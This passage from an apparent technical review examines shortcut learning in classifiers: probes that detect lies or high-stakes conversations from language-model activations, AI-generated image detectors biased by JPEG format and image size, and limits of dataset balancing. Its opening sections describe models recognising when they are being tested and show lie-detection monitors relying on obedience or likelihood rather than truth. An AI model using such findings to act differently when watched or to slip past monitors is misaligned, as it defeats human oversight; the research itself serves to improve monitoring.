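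Larger models may rely less on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small and medium-sized models to explain why they thought a prompt was or was not a test. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90 per cent of the reasons concerned format or artificial-looking details. At around 12 billion parameters, the share fell to about 60 per cent, and the models more often inferred the purpose of the prompt or recognised a benchmark. A model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer, but a separate analysis of two of the models is consistent with this trend. The most influential 5 per cent of tokens accounted for about 70 per cent of the signal in the smaller model and 45 per cent in the larger one.

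### Lie detection when the truth breaks an instruction

In most training data for lie detectors, the honest answer is also the model's most likely answer and the one that best follows its instructions. A probe can therefore learn to detect likelihood or instruction-following instead of truth. To test which of these probes learn, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, 2026) had three language models answer 1,486 questions twice, once as the ordinary assistant and once in a role with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say, even if it fits the role.

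These system prompts alone predict the label, because every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false answer follows a role prompt. In a further test, both answers therefore follow the same role prompt, which counterbalances the test set for system prompt. The false answer is then both more likely and more obedient than the true one, because it fits the role.

For training, von Klinski and colleagues used simple facts about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols. A third of the examples are plain statements and a third are negated ones, all in response to a request to state a fact. The remaining third are yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For instance, the instruction in the system prompt is to answer "No" to any question, and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O, so the model can obey only by answering falsely. Of the total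 probability the models assigned to "Yes" and "No", more than 99 per cent went to the obedient answer.

These questions supply examples in which truth and obedience conflict, but they don't create equal shares. With 600 examples, and counting a true statement as obeying the request for a fact, the set looks like this:

| | Statement, obeys | Statement, disobeys | Question, obeys | Question, disobeys |
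|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| False | 0 | 200 | 100 | 0 |

A rule that treats obedient answers as true is right for 400 of the 600 examples (67 per cent). Each column also contains only one class, so a rule that combines obedience with the type of example is always right. To fill the empty cells for questions, a developer could put the same instruction to answer "No" before questions whose correct answer is "No". For statements, the developer could add requests to state something false.

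The new probe nevertheless did far better than most earlier ones on Llama 3.3 70B. Von Klinski and colleagues compared it with nine others, including one they had adapted to chat themselves. With the shared role prompt, its AUROC was 0.976, while the others' ranged from 0.325 to 0.901.

They also built three sets of questions in which one suspected shortcut consistently points to the false answer:

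- For likelihood, the prompt contains a long game in which false answers earn points, so that another false answer becomes the likely continuation.
- For belief, the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows replies that disagree with her.
- For obedience, the model must put its answer in square brackets. Asked for 7 + 6, the choices are "(13)", which is true but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]".

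The table compares the new probe with three of the earlier ones. "Statements only" is the adapted probe, trained on similar data without the forced wrong answers. "Paired answers" was trained on true and false answers to the same prompts. "Did you lie?" reads the model's activations as it answers that follow-up question.

| Probe | Original prompts | Shared role prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Obedience |
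|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Statements only | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Paired answers | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |

Eight of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.4 on the obedience test, so they usually ranked the false answer in the correct brackets as more honest. The ninth scored 0.956 on that test but 0.000 on the belief test.

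The training data for the paired-answers probe balanced the system prompt by giving each prompt both a true and a false answer, so the prompt alone did not predict the label. With the shared role prompt, this probe was the best of the earlier probes on all three language models. That fits the theory, although its training set was also by far the largest, with almost 130,000 answers. The true answers repeated information from the system prompt and the false ones contradicted it, so the training data did not separate truth from agreement with the prompt.

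The new probe's perfect scores on the three special tests are weaker evidence than they look, because its training data were designed to remove these shortcuts. The role-play results are better evidence, but they don't exclude the combined rule. With a role prompt, the true answer always breaks character, because von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions on which the role and the facts conflict. Questions that a flat-earther would answer correctly would help separate truth from disobedience. Truth is still the simpler explanation, since a linear probe could use the combined rule only if the activations already encoded that combination.

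Their ablation, which changes the probe one step at a time, shows where the improvement came from:

| Version | Shared role prompt | Obedience |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statements, read at the last word | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Read at the end of the turn instead | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Chat layout added | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Forced wrong answers added, same topics | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Most of the gain on role-play came from reading the activations at a different token, which is unrelated to balance. The forced wrong answers added 0.090 and account for nearly all of the gain on obedience. Adding these answers comes closer than anything else in these monitoring studies to isolating the effect of breaking a correlation, because the topics and the type of probe stayed the same. However, it also introduced a new type of question along with the conflict. A control that used the same questions with instructions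 to answer correctly would separate the two effects.

The results on other models were mixed. On Gemma 3, the new probe scored 0.900 with the shared role prompt, slightly below the paired-answers probe's 0.934. On Gemma 4 it reached 0.988, while the statements-only probe fell to 0.215. Fictional roles were the hardest. For the British wizard from the Harry Potter books, the new probe scored 0.892 on Llama but only 0.693 on Gemma 3.

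The Gemma 4 results also show the risk of relying on a list of known shortcuts. The "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three special tests and 1.000 with the original prompts, but 0.171 with the shared role prompt, so it usually ranked the true answer as the more dishonest one. Its perfect score must have depended heavily on the original prompts themselves. Using prewritten answers probably did not cause the drop, at least on Llama, where the same probe scored 0.991 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounding factors probably remain to be found.

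### Detecting high-stakes conversations

Researchers tested the lie detectors on short answers elicited for that purpose. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probe on more natural data. The probe detects high-stakes conversations, which they define as those where the model's actions or answers could have serious consequences. They trained it entirely on messages from GPT-4o.

Their method generates messages in close to matched pairs. One prompt requested a high-stakes and a low-stakes situation from GPT-4o, with the same topic, the same kind of people and similar lengths. In one pair, the high-stakes situation is a teacher and students discovering that a chemical plant is discharging waste into the sea, and the low-stakes situation is another class losing interest in composting. A second prompt called for one message per situation, with the two messages as similar as possible and the same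 in tone, language, style and length. Both messages in this pair are anxious questions in English. The requested tone, language, style and length were therefore counterbalanced across the classes at this stage.

The filtering may have upset that balance. GPT-4o rated the stakes in each message from 1 to 10, and McKenzie and colleagues removed messages with scores from 4 to 7 or low confidence. They also removed messages dominated by telltale words. If only one message in a pair was removed, the other no longer had a counterpart. The paper gives counts of the 8,000 remaining messages by tone, language, style and length, but doesn't break them down by class.

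The word filter only partly worked, since a word-count classifier was still 88.9 per cent accurate on the training data. Some of its strongest words, such as "crisis" and "emergency", are reasonable evidence of high stakes. Others, such as "minor" and "minimal", suggest that the text GPT-4o generated still stated the class directly. The probe learned to rely on some of these word cues. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same message without the word "emergency".

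The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages. It averaged about 0.916 on six outside datasets, which is good transfer for a probe that had never trained on a real conversation. A classifier based on word statistics did much worse on the outside data, so the probe had learned more than word statistics.

The outside datasets were probably easier to classify than data from real use, because McKenzie and colleagues had removed the ambiguous cases. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and test data, so the probe's score measures how well it reproduces GPT-4o's judgement. In a small sample, human annotators agreed with GPT-4o 87 per cent of the time and with one another 78 per cent.

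A probe with a good AUROC can also miss many high-stakes conversations when its threshold is set to limit false alarms. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones, against 55 per cent for the best language model prompted or fine-tuned for the task. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 and raise 99 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using it as a first filter that needs little compute, with a larger model checking the uncertain cases.

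Further training on 32 labelled examples from the target dataset, half of them high-stakes, noticeably improved the average AUROC on the four datasets that had examples to spare for training. With more examples, the probe outperformed Llama-3.3-70B prompted to do the same task. Even with 256 real examples, probes trained on both real and synthetic data did better than probes trained on the real examples alone. Part of the gap between synthetic and real performance therefore comes from differences that balancing the synthetic set can't remove. One such difference is how many kinds of conversation the set covers, which is the subject of *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026).

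None of these figures measures the effect of balancing, because McKenzie and colleagues did not train a probe on an unbalanced version of their data. In the closest experiment, reported in an appendix, they trained on a single tone, language, length or style and tested on the others, with little loss of accuracy. But a probe can't use tone to predict the class when every training message has the same tone, so the experiment tests whether the probe generalizes to tones missing from its training data, not whether it would learn a shortcut. A developer could easily run the missing control with the existing messages by training one probe on a set in which most high-stakes messages are angry and most low-stakes ones are casual, training another on a balanced set of the same size, and comparing the two on the same six datasets.

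## Transfer to real data: detectors of AI-generated images

Research on detecting AI-generated images includes something close to the control missing from the high-stakes study: the same network trained on unbalanced and balanced data, then tested on images from other sources. The task suits this comparison because the imbalance arises by itself. Photographs are usually JPEG files of many sizes, and JPEG compression leaves faint traces in the pixels. Researchers usually save a generator's output as lossless PNG files of one fixed size. A training set collected without further precautions therefore looks like this:

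| | JPEG, varied sizes | PNG, fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | all | none |
| Generated images | none | all |

A network can sort this set perfectly by detecting compression. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) explains why the problem is worse for detecting generated images than for ordinary image recognition. A cow still looks like a cow after compression, but generated images often look just like photographs, so a detector has to rely on the kind of faint traces that compression and resizing create or erase.

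The target property is whether a model generated the image, so the designer can't generate both classes. The designer also can't undo JPEG compression, because a JPEG photograph saved as a PNG keeps its compression traces. The practical solution is to give the generated images the format, size and content of the photographs. This balances the set, but only with the values of these factors found in the photographs.

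### Equalising format and size in GenImage

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, did this with GenImage, a benchmark of ImageNet photographs and images from eight generators. Most of the photographs are JPEGs saved at quality 96 out of 100. The generated images are PNGs in four sizes, from 128 to 1,024 pixels square.

They first checked whether detectors used the file format to classify images. When they compressed the generated test images, a standard network (ResNet50) labelled many more of them as photographs. Compression might have destroyed the traces of generation, so they also compressed photographs from a losslessly stored collection. A network trained on Midjourney images recognised 80 per cent of these photographs before compression, 95 per cent at quality 95 and all of them at quality 60. Photographs have no traces of generation to destroy, so the network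 must have learned to treat compression as a sign of a photograph.

An image's original size can reveal whether it is real or generated, even though the network resizes every image to 224 pixels square. Shrinking a 450-pixel photograph by half leaves different traces from slightly shrinking a 256-pixel generated image. A detector trained on 128-pixel images from the generator BigGAN recognised most photographs as real, but did worse on photographs of about 128 pixels.

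Grommelt and colleagues equalised the format by keeping only photographs of quality 96 and compressing an equal number of generated images to the same quality. They then compressed all the test images to quality 95. Networks trained on this balanced set averaged 67.2 per cent accuracy over all combinations of training and test generator, compared with 53.9 per cent for networks trained on the original files. Both sets of networks were tested on the same images, so the gain came from the training data. When the test images were compressed to quality 60, the figures fell to 55.1 and 50.6 per cent. The balanced set contained only one compression level, which may explain part of its drop.

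To equalise size as well, they used photographs measuring 450 to 550 pixels on each side and the three generators that produce 512-pixel images. They matched the number of photographs and generated images in each ImageNet category, and cropped every image to 450 pixels before shrinking it. Average accuracy across the generators rose from 71.7 to 82.7 per cent for ResNet50 and from 74.1 to 85.8 per cent for Swin-T, a different type of network. The balanced sets had about 75,000 images instead of 320,000, so more data can't explain the gain. Equalising the format alone had improved transfer to other generators only slightly. Most of the gain came with the second step, which changed size, content and cropping together.

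Grommelt and colleagues compressed the PNG test images before testing the balanced networks on them, but the scores for the original networks appear to come from untouched files. Those files had the same link between format and class as the original training data, which helped the original networks. The gain of 11 points may therefore understate the benefit of balanced training. One score fell by about 7 points, that of networks trained on Stable Diffusion images and tested on images from Wukong, another 512-pixel generator, probably because the networks could no longer use size.

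The real and generated images still differed in other ways. Stable Diffusion was trained on the web collection LAION, while the photographs came from ImageNet, so a detector could learn the difference in style between the two collections. Some generators also mark their output with a hidden fingerprint, which identifies those generators but doesn't help detect images from others.

### Equal formats with unequal histories

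A simpler remedy is to save every image as a JPEG with identical compression settings, as *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) does. But a photograph that was already a JPEG has then been compressed twice, and a generated PNG only once. Grommelt and colleagues make the same objection to compressing training images at random, because a second compression leaves its own traces.

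*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which the real images arrived as WebP files and the generated ones as JPEGs. Converting everything to JPEG would have made double JPEG compression a sign of a generated image. The nuisance factor is therefore an image's whole processing history, which its file extension doesn't show.

Much simpler mistakes still occur in test collections. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examined 250 real and 250 generated images from one of its test collections. All the real ones shared one set of JPEG compression settings and all the generated ones shared another, so the file header alone separated the classes. One detector had an AUROC of 0.996 on this collection, but the paper's results can't show how much of that came from recognising generated images.

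### Making a fake from every photograph

Matching formats and sizes does not match content. *Aligned* training sets do this by making each fake from a particular photograph. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, call their version B-Free and build it in four steps:

1. They take a photograph from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and keep the largest central crop.
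2. They give it to a Stable Diffusion 2.1 model that normally redraws a marked area, but leave the mark empty. The model encodes the photograph, runs its diffusion steps (which repeatedly remove noise) and decodes a new image with the same content.
3. They make two further versions in which the model replaces an object, once with another of the same category and once with one from a different category.
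4. For each of these three images, they make a copy with the original background pixels restored.

Each of the 51,517 photographs yields six fakes, or 309,102 in total. The second step creates a matched pair. The replaced objects broaden coverage, and the restored backgrounds produce fakes that are partly real photograph, so the network has to recognise traces that appear in only part of an image. During training, Guillaro and colleagues draw equal numbers of real and fake images, blur and compress images at random, and avoid resizing.

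They tested these steps separately on images from seven generators and three social networks. The table gives average AUROC and *balanced accuracy* (the mean of the accuracies on real and fake images) at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The autoencoder in the second row is the part of the generator that compresses an image and then decodes it.

| Fakes used in training | AUROC | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
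| New images generated from text descriptions | 0.935 | 61.9 |
| Copies passed through an autoencoder | 0.946 | 80.7 |
| Copies made with diffusion steps | 0.947 | 81.4 |
| Diffusion copies and same-category replacements | 0.980 | 92.2 |
| Replacements from other categories added | 0.990 | 95.2 |
| Scaling, noise and other changes added | 0.993 | 96.4 |

Making the fakes by copying the photographs, instead of generating them from text descriptions, raised balanced accuracy by almost 20 points but AUROC by only about 0.01. The network trained on text-based fakes already ranked most images correctly, but its scores were often on the wrong side of the threshold. Alignment mainly corrected that, which matters because developers rarely have labelled images from the next generator to choose a new threshold with. The replacements and other changes added another 15 points of balanced accuracy and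 most of the gain in AUROC. They also made the fakes more varied, so this second gain does not measure the effect of balance alone.

A comparison with D³, a dataset of about 8 million images that four generators made from text, gives a similar result. The same network had an AUROC of 0.990 whether it was trained on D³ or on one version of B-Free, but its balanced accuracy was 87.5 per cent with D³ and 95.2 per cent with B-Free.

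Guillaro and colleagues also tested the full B-Free system on images collected from the web. Its balanced accuracy on WildRF was 95.6 per cent for Facebook, 86.2 for Reddit and 97.3 for X. On SynthWildX, another collection from X, it was 95.6 per cent. Because each repost degrades an image, they then gathered 1,400 copies of real and fake images that had gone viral. B-Free stayed at about 92 per cent many days after the first post, while most other detectors fell below 70 per cent.

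These gains may not require exact pairs. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Artifacts*, report that loosening the match between each photograph and its copy did no harm and sometimes helped. They conclude that aligned training works because the network learns from the slightly altered copies where the range of real images ends. The result also fits the theory of balancing, which does not require paired images.

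### Traces of the copying process

An autoencoder's copy of a photograph is slightly smoother than the original, so a detector can learn to treat smooth images as fake. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) counters this by adding a blurred version of each photograph to the real class, with enough blur to lose as much detail as the copy did. Without these blurred photographs, the false-alarm rate on degraded photographs rose to between 13 and 40 per cent, although the threshold was meant to allow 5 per cent. With them, smoothness alone no longer identifies a fake, but the training set is still not fully counterbalanced because all the sharp images are real.

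The traces can also be specific to one autoencoder. An image that has passed through an autoencoder changes little when it passes through again, and Pandey used this to detect fakes without training a classifier. The method detected 94 to 100 per cent of the images from four Stable Diffusion versions, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, when it used the exact decoder that had produced them, but only 7 to 42 per cent when it used a nearly identical decoder. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) found a similar limit when it reproduced an earlier method that trains detectors on autoencoder copies. The detectors worked on generators that shared the autoencoder but performed poorly on others.

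*Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of copying the same photographs. One used an autoencoder, and the other degraded each photograph and restored it with SRGAN, a network that sharpens low-resolution images. Both kept the content, size and format the same. The detector trained on autoencoder copies did better on images from diffusion models, and the one trained on SRGAN copies did better on images from GANs, an older type of generator.

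Training one detector on both kinds of copy did not combine their strengths. Li and colleagues attribute this to conflicting updates during training, so they train two detectors separately and learn how to combine them. But the conflict they measured was weaker than this explanation suggests. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of updates was 0.015, so the updates were mostly unrelated, and they opposed each other in 14 of 50 batches. Whatever the cause, an aligned set can balance every nuisance factor and still cover only one kind of fake.

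### Measuring what compression does to a detector

Researchers usually test robustness by compressing all the test images and recording the loss of accuracy. Ricker and colleagues measure how each image's score changes instead. If *C*(*x*) is the detector's estimated probability that image *x* is generated, and *T*(*x*) is the image after compression or another transformation, the *score shift* is

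Δ(*x*) = *C*(*T*(*x*)) − *C*(*x*)

The measure adds the average score shift on real images to the average score shift on generated images. Suppose compression raises the average score of real images from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers that of generated images from 0.9 to 0.7. The shifts of +0.2 and −0.2 cancel, so the detector has become less certain without favouring a class. If the scores instead fall from 0.1 to 0 and from 0.9 to 0.4, the sum is −0.6, a shift towards "real". The measure then takes the absolute value of the sum and averages it over several strengths of the transformation, giving a value between 0 and 2.

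To test the measure, Ricker and colleagues trained three detectors on the same 800 photographs and 800 matching images from the generator FLUX. When they compressed both classes at random qualities, the measured JPEG bias was 0.05. When they compressed only the photographs, it was 1.06, and compression shifted scores towards "real". When they compressed only the fakes, it was 0.88, and scores shifted towards "generated". The direction of the shift followed the compressed class, so the imbalance must have caused it. The comparison with the first detector is less exact, because that detector was also trained on many more compression levels.

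An ordinary robustness test would have given similar results for the two biased detectors, although they made opposite mistakes. But the new measure can also mislead. If a detector trained on balanced data relies only on traces of generation, compression that erases those traces will lower its scores for fakes and leave its scores for photographs near zero, so the measure will falsely indicate bias. The shift in scores for photographs alone is more informative, which is why Grommelt and colleagues tested compressed photographs.

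Ricker and colleagues tested six published detectors and found bias in all of them. B-Free was stable under light and moderate JPEG compression on their main dataset but more sensitive to compression on a second one. Shrinking or rotating images also shifted its scores.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, balanced the formats of a test set instead. They made four versions of each of 7,200 images: unprocessed, JPEG, WebP and a simulation of three reposts on social media. They scored detectors on all 16 pairings of one version for the real images and one for the fakes. If a detector ignores format, swapping the two versions should make little difference. The average change in AUROC after a swap was 0.076 for B-Free and 0.069 for DDA, which also compresses each copy to the JPEG quality of its photograph. For other trained detectors, the average change ranged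 from 0.006 to 0.357. B-Free's AUROC was 0.709 in its worst pairing, so aligned training had not removed its dependence on format.

### Scores that change with the test set

Correcting a test set can change an unmodified detector's score, which is easiest to see in methods that involve no training. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) corrected 1,500 GenImage images by saving them as JPEGs of quality 95, and the overall AUROC of the detectors they tested changed by no more than 0.01. The apparent effect of further compression changed more. Heavy compression had seemed to improve one detector by 0.022 on the original files, but this implausible gain halved after the correction.

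Image size can be a much stronger shortcut. Pandey found that every real image in Chameleon, a widely used benchmark of images from the web, is 500 pixels wide, while only one of the 11,170 generated images is. A detector that used only width would therefore classify all but one of the images correctly.

The choice between two reasonable ways of correcting for image size can determine which detector performs better. Synthbuster pairs generated images with much larger camera photographs, so Pandey matched their sizes by either shrinking or cropping the photographs. With shrunken photographs, a detector trained only on photographs and their copies caught 4.4 percentage points more fakes than one trained on 162,000 generated images, but with cropped photographs it caught 9.7 points fewer. Both methods equalise the number of pixels, but shrinking alters fine detail, while cropping keeps only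 a small part of the scene.

Synthbuster also had a format problem. Guillaro and colleagues chose it because its files were supposedly uncompressed, but its images from Adobe's generator Firefly were JPEGs saved as PNGs, and Ricker and colleagues left them out. B-Free still recognised these images, with a balanced accuracy of 99.7 per cent.

### New generators and shared images

Xu and colleagues also ran the most extensive recent test of aligned training, evaluating published detectors on 24 image collections in November 2026. The table gives average AUROC for two aligned detectors and two others.

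| | Standard benchmarks | Images from the web | Latest generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | 0.959 | 0.855 | 0.671 |
| DDA | 0.970 | 0.903 | 0.791 |
| SimplicityPrevails | 0.976 | 0.972 | 0.872 |
| SaySee | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.963 |

B-Free's results on web images varied widely. Its AUROC was 0.976 on WildRF, which Guillaro and colleagues had also used, but 0.655 on a newer collection from Reddit. It was 0.672 on RealChain, which Liu and colleagues built by repeatedly sharing and editing images from recent generators. On one set of recent images it fell to 0.377, meaning that B-Free usually scored a fake as more real than a photograph. Newer generators and heavier processing often occur together in these collections, so it is hard to tell which lowered the scores more.

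Results for individual generators show that new models alone make detection harder. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that B-Free correctly classified about 99 per cent of images for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2 and XL, but 78 per cent for Stable Diffusion 3, 72 per cent for GPT-Image-2 and 60 per cent for GPT-Image-1.5. Retraining B-Free on the paper's own data raised the two GPT-Image figures by only 3 to 4 percentage points. Guillaro and colleagues had warned that B-Free would probably fail on generators that work completely differently from Stable Diffusion.

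The better results in the table came from newer pretrained networks. SimplicityPrevails is a linear classifier on the frozen features of one such network and uses no aligned copies. SaySee, Xu and colleagues' own method, uses no generated images for training. It uses a model that represents images and text in the same space, and scores an image by whether it lies closer to descriptions of AI-generated images or of real ones.

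SaySee balances text descriptions instead of images. It pairs "an AI-generated painting of an animal" with "a painting of an animal made by a human artist", and does the same for 50 combinations of image type and subject. Replacing a single pair of descriptions with this set raised the average AUROC from 0.935 to 0.980, though the new set also included the names of 18 generators. Text descriptions captured compression poorly, so Xu and colleagues measured how 132 changes of size and format shifted the scores of real photographs, and subtracted the expected shift. The pretrained model's training data probably already included many generated images, so SaySee's success does not show that a detector can be built without them.

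Retraining older detectors on images from new generators can improve them a great deal. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026, matched them with photographs of similar subjects, and saved everything as JPEG. Most of the 15 published detectors they tested were right about half the time, usually because they labelled almost every image as real. B-Free was not among them. After retraining on 12,660 images from the collection, one of these detectors, AIDE, improved from 49.7 to 87.1 per cent. But the test images came from the same 26 generators, so the improvement reflects better coverage rather than transfer. Many of the photographs, which came from the web, had probably already been JPEG-compressed, so the retrained detectors may also have learned to recognise a second compression.

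## When a balanced set still fails on real data

A classifier trained on balanced text can still fail on new material, as the image detector B-Free did. The main reasons are that the list of nuisance factors may be incomplete, the training set may lack some kinds of text that occur in use, generated text may differ from real text in every class, and one class may be much rarer in use than in training.

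### Factors missing from the list

If a developer balances the scam set for language but overlooks a greeting that most of the scams share, the classifier may rely on the greeting more than it would have without the balancing, because the greeting is the easiest cue left.

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, measured this shift by planting two shortcuts in each of six small tasks. One was a telltale word or number, and the other was a match between the two halves of the input, such as the same final number in both sequences. They trained BERT in ways that discouraged only the first shortcut, as if nobody had noticed the second. The method closest to balancing gave less weight to examples that the first shortcut predicted correctly.

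The table shows the percentage of predictions that agreed with each shortcut before and after this correction. For a classifier that does not use a shortcut, this percentage is about 50%.

| Task | First shortcut | Second shortcut | Accuracy with neither present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare first numbers | 98.6 → 50.1 | 53.4 → 59.0 | 94.5 → 94.0 |
| Compare sums | 97.8 → 49.9 | 60.6 → 90.4 | 83.0 → 80.1 |
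| Check whether sums are divisible | 97.9 → 50.1 | 68.7 → 99.5 | 49.9 → 49.9 |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 90.2 → 48.6 | 75.0 → 99.9 | 67.6 → 67.1 |
| Evaluate logical statements | 84.7 → 49.2 | 63.7 → 90.4 | 100.0 → 99.7 |
| Resolve pronouns by common sense | 92.4 → 47.4 | 72.7 → 100.0 | 50.2 → 51.1 |

In most tasks, BERT had replaced one shortcut with another and was no better at the task itself, but a developer who tested only for the first shortcut would have thought the correction had worked. This shift was smallest for comparing first numbers, which BERT had largely learned to do anyway. A method that makes the network less confident on examples the first shortcut makes easy reduced reliance on the second shortcut in three of the six tasks, so the shift isn't inevitable.

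When Ravichander and colleagues planted only the first shortcut and corrected for it, BERT's accuracy on the two hardest tasks, divisibility and pronouns, stayed at 50 to 53 per cent. A poor score after balancing may therefore mean that the classifier can't learn the target property from the data, rather than that a shortcut remains.

BERT is a small, old network, and these corrections changed the training rather than the data, but balancing has the same weakness. Schrouff and colleagues' digit networks did much worse when a green cross added a second cue that the balancing did not cover. One recent lie-detection probe passed every test for a known shortcut, but usually ranked the two answers in the wrong order when both followed the same role prompt.

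No analysis of the training data alone can complete the list of nuisance factors. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) explains that two accounts of how the data arose can predict exactly the same training set but imply that different features will remain reliable elsewhere. For instance, a collection of Spanish code and English prose is equally consistent with a developer wanting a code detector and with one wanting a Spanish detector.

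*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) argues that models shift to relying on other shortcuts mainly when developers have failed to identify them all. That may be true, but developers can rarely know whether they have found every shortcut, and testing often doesn't reveal the ones they missed. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), evaluations mainly confirm that a classifier avoids the known shortcuts, not that it uses meaningful features.

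Matched pairs offer the best protection against unlisted factors during training. For testing, the developer needs data from several sources that were not used to build the set, because a shortcut that works on one source is less likely to work on all of them. The developer adds any factor found this way to the list, balances it, and repeats the earlier audits.

### Whether to balance every feature

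A more ambitious response is to balance everything. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill et al., 2021) argues that no single word should predict the class in a dataset meant to test language understanding, and therefore counts every correlation between a single word and the class as spurious. For example, "amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but "hardly amazing" is not praise.

They also show why collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. Suppose writers think of positive and negative reviews containing "amazing" equally often, but reject a share *r* of the negative ones and start again. Positive reviews then make up 1 / (2 − *r*) of those they keep. With *r* = 0.2, this is 55.6 per cent, however large the dataset. A larger dataset only makes the imbalance easier to detect, since 55.6 per cent is 1.1 standard deviations from an even split in 100 reviews and 11 in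 10,000.

In SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, Gardner and colleagues found a very large number of words whose imbalance across classes was too great to be chance, including ordinary words such as "for" and "there". These weak cues affected a fine-tuned network, which gave a class 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the input was a single word strongly associated with that class than when it was a word with little association.

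In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that balancing more and more features is bound to fail. In their example, the training texts "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once in each class, so no single word predicts the class, but a classifier can memorise the four pairs. It might then label "not very good" as positive because the phrase contains "very good".

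Balancing word pairs as well would require as many negative examples of "very good" as positive ones, and then no classifier could learn what the phrase means. More generally, if a dataset is balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest text, nothing in the texts predicts the class.

The counts in this example follow the same pattern as the earlier table in which language and length together determined the class. Counts alone cannot show whether this pattern is a flaw. It was a flaw in the earlier table because the combination of language and length had nothing to do with code, but in this example the classifier should learn the combination of "not" and "bad".

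Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, concludes that identifying which correlations to remove requires knowledge of the task. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses the sentiment, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves it unchanged, so the correlation with "pizza" is the one to remove.

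Eisenstein also works out when no part of such a sentence would predict its sentiment. The food would have to be unrelated to the sentiment, and exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones would have to contain a negation. Real text almost never meets such conditions, and failing to meet them is not in itself a bias. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) draws a similar distinction and points out that the label depends on some features that others call spurious.

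Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument therefore rules out balancing everything, but not counterbalancing, which balances only the factors that the developer considers irrelevant. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and can improve performance on new data.

Two of their objections still apply. First, stronger models can exploit weaker cues, so a list of factors that was long enough for one model may be too short for the next. They point to benchmarks such as HellaSWAG, whose makers filtered out examples that existing models found easy. Accuracy started at 47 per cent and later models reached 93, but that rise could reflect better language skills rather than subtler shortcuts.

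The other is that some correlations are useful when the text leaves something out. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else should assume the recipient is happy. A dataset with equal numbers of happy and unhappy recipients would hide this fact. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, where they agree that balancing is desirable.

They recommend three alternatives to more balancing: training on more varied contexts (such as negation and sarcasm), letting classifiers decline to answer, and using few or no training examples. Declining is the easiest to combine with a counterbalanced set. A sentiment classifier they tested labelled a review "positive" with 99.99 per cent confidence, though the review said only that the film had been surprisingly different from what the writer expected. A classifier that could answer "unclear" would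 have less need to guess from the word "great".

### Kinds of example that the set lacks

A counterbalanced training set for scam detection may contain no transcripts of voice messages. Two classifiers can then agree on every training message but give opposite answers for every voice message, and the class counts in the set give no reason to prefer the correct one. Whether this matters depends on how much of what a classifier learns from other kinds of message also applies to voice messages.

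Checkervarty measured this in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, using probes for three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. The probes were tested on fourteen evaluation sets, each containing one kind of conversation, such as medical transcriptions or replies that contradict a supplied document. The prompts used to generate the training data described these kinds and rotated through them for both classes, so each class covered them about equally.

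| | High-stakes situations | Harmful replies | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation sets | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Training conversations needed | 110–170 | 110–350 | 350 or more |
| AUROC on other kinds, generated text | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| AUROC on other kinds, real text | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Gain kept without the tested kind, real text | 95% | 76% | 51% |

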